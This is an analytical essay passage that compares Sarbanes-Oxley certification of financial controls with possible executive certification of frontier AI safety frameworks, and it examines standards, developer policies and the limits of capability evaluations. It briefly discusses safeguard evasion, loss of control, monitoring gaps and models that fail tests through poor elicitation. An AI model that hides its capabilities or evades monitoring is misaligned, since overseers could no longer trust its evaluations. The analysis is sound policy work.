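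If the bank had not asked for security, Chewco might have passed the 3 per cent test, and investors would have learned nothing more about Enron's debts. In January 2003 the FASB replaced that test, for many such entities, with one based on who would bear most of an entity's likely losses. Executives had already been certifying accounts under the old test for five months.

### When following the rules is not enough

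The SEC cited *United States v. Simon* (1969) when it explained that "fairly present" requires more than complying with rules like the 3 per cent test. The three convicted accountants worked for a forerunner of Coopers & Lybrand, the firm that later wrote COSO's framework.

Their client, Continental Vending Machine Corporation, had lent money to an affiliate, which lent it on to Continental's president, Harold Roth. By September 1962 the affiliate owed Continental about $3.5 million. It could not repay because Roth could not repay the affiliate. Roth arranged collateral for the debt, but about 80 per cent of it was Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose their value if Continental failed. A footnote in the accounts reported the debt and said that the collateral was worth more than the net amount due. It did not disclose that Roth had borrowed the money or what the collateral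 was.

Eight leading accountants testified that accepted principles and auditing standards did not require the auditors to disclose either fact. The judge told the jury that evidence of compliance with the standards could be "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive", and the appeals court agreed. Following the standards is good evidence that an auditor acted honestly, but it is not a complete defence if he knows the accounts are misleading.

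Prosecutors could therefore bring a case against Continental's auditors without a detailed rule against what they had done, but the case depended on the auditors knowing the facts that made the footnote misleading and on the jury seeing why those facts mattered. It is much easier to explain to a jury why a company's own shares are poor security for its president's debt than why a set of controls was inadequate.

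### Five years of instructions

The SEC and the PCAOB wrote the instructions for certifying and reporting on controls while companies were already doing it.

| Date | New requirement or guidance | What companies still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | The SEC orders sworn statements about recent financial reports | Any requirement to report on controls |
| August 2002 | Permanent certificates cover "disclosure controls" | An SEC definition of internal control and a method for evaluating it |
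| June 2003 | An SEC rule requires annual reports on internal control, based on a recognised framework | Instructions for managers and a new auditing standard |
| June 2004 | The SEC approves the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2) | Instructions for managers |
| May 2007 | The SEC approves guidance for managers, and the PCAOB adopts a shorter auditing standard, AS 5 | Reports by auditors on smaller companies, which Congress exempted in 2010 |

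The SEC took the first step on 27 June 2002, a month before the Act. Using its power to investigate companies, it issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*, which applied to companies with revenues above $1.2 billion. Each company's chief executive and finance chief had to swear that its recent reports were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. They also had to say whether they had reviewed the statement with the board's audit committee. The SEC estimated that this would take about 25 hours. Its published list named 947 companies (SEC, 2002), most of which had to file by 14 August.

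More than 95 per cent of the companies with that deadline certified on time, according to Hirtle's *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2003). The rest were all in bankruptcy proceedings or already had well-publicised accounting problems. CNN/Money's *SEC certification* (2002) names the energy company Dynegy and the cable company Adelphia among them.

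These executives swore only to the reports. From 29 August, they also had to certify their "disclosure controls and procedures", a term the SEC had just defined. Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) still referred to "so-called" disclosure controls that November. The duty to evaluate these controls applied to reporting periods ending after 29 August, so most companies had to do it for the quarter ending on 30 September. The SEC prescribed no procedures, but it recommended that companies set up a committee to consider which information was material and had to be disclosed.

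The section 404 reports on internal control took longer. When the SEC adopted its rule in June 2003, it "significantly extended" companies' time to prepare, as FindLaw notes. Large companies would first report on financial years ending on or after 15 June 2004, but the SEC later moved that date to 15 November.

Auditors needed a standard before they could examine these controls. The SEC approved that standard, AS 2, only five months before the first year-ends it covered, and the first reports for companies with calendar years were due on 16 March 2005, according to the PCAOB's *The Costs & Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404*. AS 2 was 180 pages long, but auditors and companies immediately had questions. The PCAOB's staff published 26 answers in June 2004 and three more sets by 21 January 2005, when most companies had already closed their books for the year.

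Managers had no equivalent of AS 2. In a 2005 speech, *Panel on Sarbanes-Oxley Act Compliance*, a PCAOB board member said the SEC had chosen not to tell managers how to assess their controls. It had referred them to COSO, which he thought few people at the working level of most companies understood well. In July 2006, almost four years after the first certificates, the SEC was still "planning to issue additional guidance" for managers.

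Gupta, Weirich and Turner (2013), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Public Reporting on Internal Control*, reject the common complaint that Congress acted hastily. They trace proposals for public reports on controls back more than six decades, to the McKesson & Robbins fraud. People had therefore considered the idea long before Congress acted, but nobody had written instructions for preparing the reports, perhaps because companies did not need them until Congress made the reports compulsory.

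### The first year of control reports

Managers mostly followed the auditors' standard, AS 2, because it was the only detailed one. At a public meeting in April 2005, companies complained that AS 2 and their auditors in effect controlled management's own assessment, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*.

The PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) says that many companies documented their controls for the first time, although the law had required them to have such controls since 1977. Some finished so late that their auditors had to plan the audit without a complete set of controls to examine. Most of the auditors whose work the PCAOB inspected ran two separate audits, one of the accounts and one of the controls, instead of using each to inform the other.

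Most auditors also worked from the bottom up, starting with detailed controls over individual transactions, such as the approval of a $40,000 invoice. They should have started with company-wide controls, such as limits on senior managers' ability to override that approval. Working from the bottom up wasted time on low-risk items and made some audits less reliable, because high-risk areas got too little attention. Some auditors also accepted managers' claims that a second control made up for a faulty one, without testing the second control.

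Auditors had a reason to test too much, because they did not know how PCAOB inspectors would judge their work. Many were reluctant to use their own judgement or even to advise clients informally. They were also short of staff. James Turley, then head of Ernst & Young, recalls that the firm resigned from some audits because it did not have enough people to do them well.

Complying with section 404 cost an average of $4.36 million in the first year, 39 per cent more than companies had estimated in 2004, according to a Financial Executives International survey of 217 companies (Accounting Today's *FEI Survey SOX 404 Compliance Costs Up 39 Percent*). That was less than a tenth of one per cent of these companies' revenues, which averaged $5 billion. The burden was heavier for smaller companies. Audit fees at the airline JetBlue rose from $757,100 in 2003 to $1,407,100 in 2004 (Franklin's research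 review *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404*).

Costs fell in the second year, but by less than many had hoped. A second survey by the same association, of 238 companies, found an average cost of $3.8 million, down 16.3 per cent (PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006)). Fees for the auditor's attestation fell by 13 per cent.

By the end of August 2005, companies had filed 3,230 reports on internal control. In 444 of them, or 13.8 per cent, the controls were ineffective. Many other companies still had smaller defects. Companies surveyed by Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, had an average of about 77 defects left to correct after the year-end, almost all of them too minor to require reporting.

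Some of the favourable reports were wrong. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examines 56 companies that had to amend their first reports to admit material weaknesses that they and their auditors had missed.

Companies complained to the SEC and Congress. An executive of a firm developing childhood vaccines told a public meeting that AS 2 was "killing babies" by diverting money from research. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, then the SEC's deputy chief accountant, understood that President Bush had told the SEC's chairman to make fixing section 404 his highest priority.

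The PCAOB cut its standard from 180 pages to 65 in AS 5. Under the new standard, auditors were to start with company-wide controls and concentrate on the greatest risks. They no longer gave a separate opinion on management's assessment, only one on the controls themselves. PCAOB member Charley Niemeier called the change "a distinction without a difference" because the core principles had survived. The first standard was therefore usable, but companies and auditors spent several years learning how to use it.

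### Did investors learn anything from the sworn statements?

The June 2002 order let researchers study certification before the Act's other reforms took effect. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, by Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, covers the 688 companies that had to file by 14 August. It measures abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. If a share normally rises by 1 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent, but rises by 1.5 per cent on such a day, its abnormal return is 0.5 per cent.

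They found no significant abnormal returns when companies certified, and none around 15 August for the companies that had failed to certify. They conclude that certification did not affect how investors valued companies. Haslem's explanation is that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (quoted in Yeager 2007, *FSU researcher*). That is plausible, since every company that failed to certify was already in visible trouble.

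Two other studies had different results. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose executives certified. Hirtle studied 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified, and estimated that their shares gained 0.85 to 1 per cent as a result. The gain was significant only for banks that certified at least five days before the deadline, perhaps because the early certifications reassured investors about the remaining banks. Hirtle suggests that investors find banks unusually hard to assess from outside, so they learn more from an executive's oath.

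Little or no effect on share prices does not settle whether certification is useful. These studies measure what investors learned within days from statements about reports that companies had already published, so they cannot show whether executives became more careful about later reports.

### Which weaknesses did companies admit?

Certification alone got some companies to disclose problems. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, searched SEC filings from August 2002 to November 2004, when executives were already certifying but auditors did not yet have to report on controls. They found 261 companies that had disclosed at least one material weakness, with 493 separate problems among them.

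The most common weaknesses concerned particular accounts, such as inventory or money owed by customers. A lack of trained accounting staff was the second most common, with 82 cases. Only 23 cases involved senior managers, for example by their overriding controls. Companies that disclosed weaknesses tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others. The study could not count companies that had weaknesses but did not disclose them or never looked for them.

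Far more companies disclosed material weaknesses once auditors had to report too. Among companies worth more than $75 million, the shareholder-advisory firm Glass, Lewis & Co. counted 313 that disclosed one in all of 2004 and 586 in the first four months of 2005, according to *How Markets Punish Material Weaknesses* (2005). Part of the increase may reflect AS 2's definition of a material weakness, which many auditors read strictly. But executives at most of these companies had been certifying for more than two years that they had evaluated their disclosure controls. The PCAOB member who gave the 2005 speech thought it clear that the new reports had exposed and corrected failures to meet those earlier duties.

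Certification alone revealed fewer weaknesses than certification combined with a framework, documented tests and an outside auditor. We cannot tell from the increase which of these three additions mattered most, because they all arrived in the same year.

Even all three together missed many weak controls. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examined companies that later corrected their accounts and could be shown to have had weak controls when they published the wrong figures. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest, and their auditors, had called the controls effective. Larger companies and those that needed outside capital were less likely to report the weaknesses.

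This sample leaves out companies whose weaknesses never led to a correction, so the percentage may not apply to them. It also relies on hindsight, and an executive may have honestly missed a weakness.

A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that only 134 had warned of material weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted weak controls when they corrected their accounts. Of the companies that admitted weaknesses at some point, 30 per cent did so before correcting their accounts, which is close to the earlier result.

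The companies that had given a warning fared worse afterwards. They were 5 to 10 per cent more likely to face class-action lawsuits, about 6 per cent more likely to face SEC action, and 15 to 26 per cent more likely to replace a top executive. The researchers allowed for differences such as the size of the error and the fall in the share price. They suggest that an executive who has reported a weakness can't plausibly deny knowing about it later. If this is right, executives had a reason not to look too hard for weaknesses, although the law required them to report any they found.

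The evidence on the accounts themselves is more encouraging. Corrections rose by 66 per cent to 1,600 in 2005 and peaked at 1,784 in 2006, then fell to a ten-year low in 2009 and stayed fairly low until 2012, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Susan Scholz of the University of Kansas compiled these figures for the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors. The early rise probably includes old errors that companies found while examining their controls. Franklin's review also concludes that section 404 improved financial reporting. But Congress changed several rules at once, and corrections may have fallen partly because companies found fewer of their errors, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the certificates.

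### HealthSouth

The first major test of the criminal certificate was the case of HealthSouth, a hospital company in Birmingham, Alabama. From 1996 to 2002, its staff invented about $2.7 billion of income. They compared each quarter's real earnings with what Wall Street expected and filled the gap with false entries. They kept many of these below $5,000 because they believed the auditors checked only larger ones.

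According to the SEC's 2003 complaint, some officers told Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, that they were worried about the sworn statement due in August 2002, and he agreed not to insist on inflating future earnings. Scrushy and his finance chief, Weston Smith, then swore that the company's past reports were accurate. If the SEC's account is correct, the oath made people inside the company more cautious about committing further fraud but did not lead them to reveal what had already happened.

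All five people who served as finance chief under Scrushy pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud. Smith was the first executive to plead guilty to false certification under the new Act. Prosecutors also charged Scrushy with false certification. His lawyers argued that the criminal section was unconstitutionally vague, but the judge let the charge go to trial. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

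The prosecutors had to prove that the reports were materially false, that Scrushy had certified them, and that he knew they were false. The first part was easy because no accepted accounting principle allows a company to record invented income, and Scrushy's signature was on the certificates. The trial was therefore mainly about what he knew. Former finance chiefs testified that he had directed the fraud, while his lawyers said the finance chiefs had hidden it from him and were now blaming him to get shorter sentences.

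Private investors face a similar problem. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2020) notes that two federal appeals courts have rejected the argument that a section 302 certificate alone supports a strong inference of guilty knowledge. If it did, any serious accounting error in a certified report would look like fraud by the person who signed it.

In 2009, after Scrushy's acquittal, an Alabama judge ruled against him in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower. The judge found that he had known of the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

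## Which AI safety documents could an executive certify against?

Accounting rules let prosecutors show that HealthSouth's reports were false. Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, had to certify that "our controls over catastrophic risk from our models are effective". To show that the certification was false, a prosecutor would need a document that defines effective controls.

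At the end of 2026, the main candidates are four documents written by outside bodies and the developers' own frontier AI frameworks. Three of the four outside documents describe good management in general. The fourth is an EU code under which developers use their frameworks to set their own limits on risk.

### Three documents on good management

In December 2023, two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation. Experts on a joint committee wrote it, and national standards bodies commented and voted on the draft. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to CEPA, a policy institute. It also requires the company to run internal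 audits and assess how its AI systems could affect people, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*.

Private firms check companies against the standard and issue certificates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft are all certified, though a certificate may cover only part of a company's AI work. Two competent auditors would usually agree on whether a company has a procedure for assessing risk and has followed it. They might disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough. The standard would not resolve this, because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

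NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers similar topics but is voluntary. NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, published drafts for comment before issuing it. The framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists desired outcomes for each. One outcome is that an organisation has procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance". NIST's table comparing the two documents pairs this item with ISO's clauses on assessing and treating risk, which also start from a limit that the organisation chooses.

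NIST's framework has no official certificate. It lists results for a company to achieve but doesn't specify how much is enough, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company had achieved one of them. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

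The European standard EN 18286:2026 went through the most formal procedure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to have a quality management system. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because its goals and definitions did not match the Act's, so it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a new standard.

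The committee that drafted prEN 18286 included experts from industry, universities and civil society. The European consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). The draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*), and the final vote closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*). Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

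The citation made EN 18286 a harmonised standard. If a company follows it, the authorities must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they prove otherwise. None of the other four candidates has this effect.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. According to *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, it gives companies a structure for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle. Two assessors could check most of this from a company's files. But StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. The head of a company that sells a recruitment tool could certify against it,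 but the general-purpose model inside that tool falls under other articles of the AI Act.

### The EU code and the developers' own frameworks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers those other articles and has a chapter on safety and security. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They published several drafts and refined the commitments in the third after reviewing comments on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

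A developer that signs the code must write its own safety and security framework. Before releasing a model, it must identify the large-scale risks the model could create, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built.

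CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but must define measurable risk tiers in advance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that developers must also explain how their thresholds guide their decisions.

Two assessors could agree on whether a developer had defined its tiers, reviewed its framework within the past twelve months and sent each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They would find it harder to agree on whether the framework was "state-of-the-art", which the code also requires. Under the code, readers should interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, because AI develops so fast. That is sensible for a regulator, but it would not help a prosecutor prove that an executive knew a statement was false. Even full adherence to the code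 is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The code also provides that a developer does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, which addresses one objection to the SEC's 1979 proposal on internal control.

Developers were writing frontier AI frameworks before the code required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. A typical framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous enough to need new safeguards.

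OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels that require safeguards. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

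Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability but lets the company accept a different level it judges adequate, for example because rivals protect similar models no better. An executive could therefore truthfully certify that the company had followed the framework even if its security was below the recommended level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

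Assessors can disagree even about a numerical threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic set a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

That left another ambiguity. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools double it, so the pace stays the same. One assessor could conclude that the model had crossed the threshold because AI had doubled the pace, while another could conclude that it had not because the pace was unchanged. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adopts the second interpretation and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

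### The SEC's test, applied to AI

The table uses the SEC's test for a control framework to grade each document, assuming the chief executive certifies that the company's controls over catastrophic risk are effective. The grades would differ for another statement. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 would score well if the executive certified only that the company manages AI in an orderly way.

| Document | Due process | Free from bias | Consistent measurement | Complete | Relevant |
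|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| NIST framework | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| EN 18286:2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Developers' own frameworks | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The grades for bias are the most open to dispute. A company is more likely to pass if a document lets it set its own limit, because few companies will choose a limit they expect to exceed, so ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU code get only "partly". EN 18286 gets a "yes" because it measures companies against the Act, which they cannot change. A developer that writes its own framework chooses the limit and the test and can amend both, so those frameworks get a "no".

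The White House told NIST to remove three subjects from its framework. Nobody can fail on a subject that has been removed, but these three have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the instructions did not affect the framework's grade. They do show that a government can remove topics from a framework for political reasons, much as Congress overrode the accountants on the investment credit in 1971.

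ISO/IEC 42001 fails on completeness. It covers everything from senior managers' responsibilities to corrective action, but it doesn't specify which dangerous abilities a developer must test for or how thorough the tests must be. A developer could follow the standard, run a weak test for help with biological weapons, and record a reassuring result that a stronger test could reverse.

The EU code passes on due process, even though a temporary group drafted it. The SEC accepted COSO's framework even though an audit firm wrote it for a committee of volunteers. The code comes closest to passing overall. Its measurement is arguably consistent enough, since COSO also asked reviewers to judge qualities as vague as a finance chief's integrity.

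But if COSO's reviewers disagreed about the finance chief, they could still ask whether a material error might get into the accounts unnoticed. GAAP defined what counted as an error, and court decisions defined "material". COSO could be a document about good management because other texts had already defined the result that managers had to achieve.

ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and EN 18286 also describe good management, but they have no equivalent of GAAP for catastrophic risk to build on. The EU code leaves each developer to define acceptable risk, and developers do so in their own frameworks. None of these outside bodies has set a level that applies to every developer, so auditors would also lack a common level to audit against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors evaluate each developer against applicable regulations, industry best practice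 and the developer's own stated policies.

### A certified company and a dangerous model

Suppose a developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers all its work on models. Its policy is not to release a model that more than doubles beginners' scores on a test of planning a biological attack. In its trial, volunteers who use only the internet average 15 points, and volunteers who also use the model average 24, or 1.6 times as much. The company records the result and releases the model. Two months later, an outside laboratory repeats the trial with better instructions for the model, and the volunteers who use it average 45, three times as much as the internet-only group.

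| Statement that the chief executive signed at release | Was it true? |
|---|---|
| "We have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate." | Yes |
| "We assessed the model's risks by our written procedure before releasing it." | Yes |
| "In our trial, the model was within our limit." | Yes |
| "The model cannot more than double a beginner's score." | No, though nobody at the company knew |
| "Based on my knowledge, the model cannot more than double a beginner's score." | Yes, but not if the executive signs it again after reading the laboratory's results |
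| "Our controls over catastrophic risk are effective." | Nobody can say without a definition |

The certificate is still valid even though the model turned out to be dangerous, because the company assessed risks and kept records as it promised. It would break the standard only if it then failed to respond to the laboratory's findings. CEPA says the real certificates likewise do not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude, Anthropic's model.

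The last statement would be the most useful to the public. In financial reporting, a single material weakness would make it false. In AI safety, a trial that missed most of the model's effect looks like a serious weakness, but no text defines how large or how likely a missed danger must be before controls count as ineffective.

The one plainly false statement depends on a limit set by the company's own rules, not by ISO/IEC 42001. If the company had set that limit at four times the beginners' score, it could have made the corresponding statement truthfully. It could also raise the limit after seeing the laboratory's results, and its next certificate would be true even if it were still selling the same model.

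### Changing the standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. That commitment meant Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

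Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, replaced this with a narrower promise. It separates the company's plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs.

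Suppose Anthropic's safeguards for a new model fall short and a careless rival is close behind. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back, and if it had released the model anyway, a certificate of compliance would have been false. Under the 2026 policy, neither promise to delay applies, so Anthropic could release the model and truthfully certify compliance if it published its reasoning. If comparison with rivals was a major part of the decision, it would also need approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but an executive's certification of that could hardly be false.

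The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two people decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the law required the chief executive to certify compliance with the policy, he would be certifying against a standard he could propose to change. By contrast, companies in 1964 could choose between accounting methods for the investment credit but could not write new ones.

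The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Whether or not they are right, changing the policy could not have made a certificate of compliance with the current version false.

Smaller amendments can have the same effect. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to resist. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. ASL-3 is a stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied that month. The sentence "we meet our ASL-3 security standard" could therefore have been false on 13 May and true the next day, without any change in security. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of outsiders finding ways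 around its safeguards.

In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The disclosure shows the value of an exact rule, since nobody could dispute that the tests were late. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The change was sensible, but the company that had broken the rule also decided how to change it.

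Not every amendment has made the policy more lenient. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. By July, Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

At other companies, the framework's requirements can change without being amended. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked this clause. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind also considers what rivals have released when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. An unacceptable model could therefore become acceptable because another company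 released a similar one with few safeguards. The executive's certificate would then depend partly on facts about a competitor that he could not check.

Some developers now keep a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet California's AI law and the EU code. Its older framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. A duty to certify would presumably apply to these compliance documents, so companies would have a reason to leave their more ambitious promises out of them.

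The EU code somewhat limits how developers can rewrite their frameworks. They must record how and why they changed the framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy, but this rule doesn't require them to publish anything. Accounting has a stronger rule, which requires auditors to report a material change of method. An AI developer could similarly be required to report whether it would still comply with last year's version of its framework.

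### The case for flexibility

Developers have good reasons not to fix their frameworks in advance. Anthropic (2026) says its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

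A fixed rule would have to treat these uncertain results as a pass or a fail. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure. It also says that lists of specific safeguards for future models proved too rigid, and it now prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low, whatever safeguards the argument relies on.

Competition gives developers another reason. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. Some safeguards may also be beyond the ability of any one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers is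 "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. It says it chose to be open about the problem instead, which deserves some credit. But if certification meant that executives faced prison for breaking their own frameworks, their lawyers would probably recommend the loose definitions.

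Anthropic has also committed to publishing a report every three to six months on its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. An executive could certify much of this, such as which tests the company ran and the results, because those statements are true or false regardless of what the policy says. GovAI recognises the gain in transparency but points out that the company is still reporting on itself. It also worries that other developers may weaken their own commitments in response.

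These arguments justify changing a standard often, but they don't justify letting the company that has to meet it decide on the changes. The FASB often amends accounting standards. Anthropic largely accepts this point. Its policy says that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, and that standards organisations and auditors might do so in the meantime. For now, the yearly outside review the policy requires covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

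An independent standard-setter would stop companies from changing their own limits, but it would still have to decide what to do about a biology trial with ambiguous results.

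## Can AI safety be measured and audited to an agreed standard?

Financial auditors also have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. Two competent auditors will usually agree on what the evidence shows because companies enter each transaction twice, deal with outsiders who keep their own records, and measure everything in money.

### What makes accounts auditable

Suppose a wholesaler sells $100,000 of goods on credit. Its bookkeeper adds $100,000 to sales and $100,000 to the money that customers owe. If the bookkeeper makes only one of these entries, the books will not balance. This double entry catches many mistakes, but not a fraud in which someone invents both entries, as the brothers at McKesson & Robbins did. So the auditor also writes to the customer, whose own books should show a debt of $100,000.

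If the customer replies that it owes only $97,000, the auditor has to decide whether the difference matters. Auditors set a materiality threshold in advance, often starting from about 5 per cent of profit before tax, which is $500,000 for a company that earns $10 million. Two errors that add $300,000 and $250,000 to profit are each below that threshold, but together they exceed it. The auditor can add them because both are in dollars.

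AI developers have something like a ledger in the transcripts of what their models write and do and the logs of their training runs, but they have less to compare it with. An auditor could check a developer's figure for the computing power it used against the data centre's records, but there is no comparable record of how dangerous the resulting model is. Outsiders can confirm claims about danger only by testing the model themselves, if the developer lets them.

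Materiality has no real counterpart in AI safety. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's test of its model's biological skill was too easy, and that the developer's monitoring missed a tenth of the conversations it should have flagged. The auditor can't add these two defects together, and there is no agreed threshold to compare a total with.

### What a passed test shows

Evaluators rely on four kinds of evidence. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests measure how well its protections resist attempts to get around them. Monitoring records show how models have behaved in use. Written safety arguments combine the other three to support a conclusion.

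Capability tests are most reassuring when the model fails. If it can't do the hardest tasks that skilled evaluators give it, it probably can't do something harder and more dangerous. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested before had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing additional hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

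Once models have nearly mastered a test, it no longer shows how much better one model is than another. Most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. This helps to measure progress, but somebody would still have to decide which point on the scale is dangerous. Abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November.

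A failed test can also mislead, because a dangerous model may fail if evaluators don't get it to perform as well as it can. Getting a model to do so, for example by giving it better instructions, tools or more time, is called "elicitation". METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 for its September evaluation, while people who want to misuse a model can spend months on it after its release. METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

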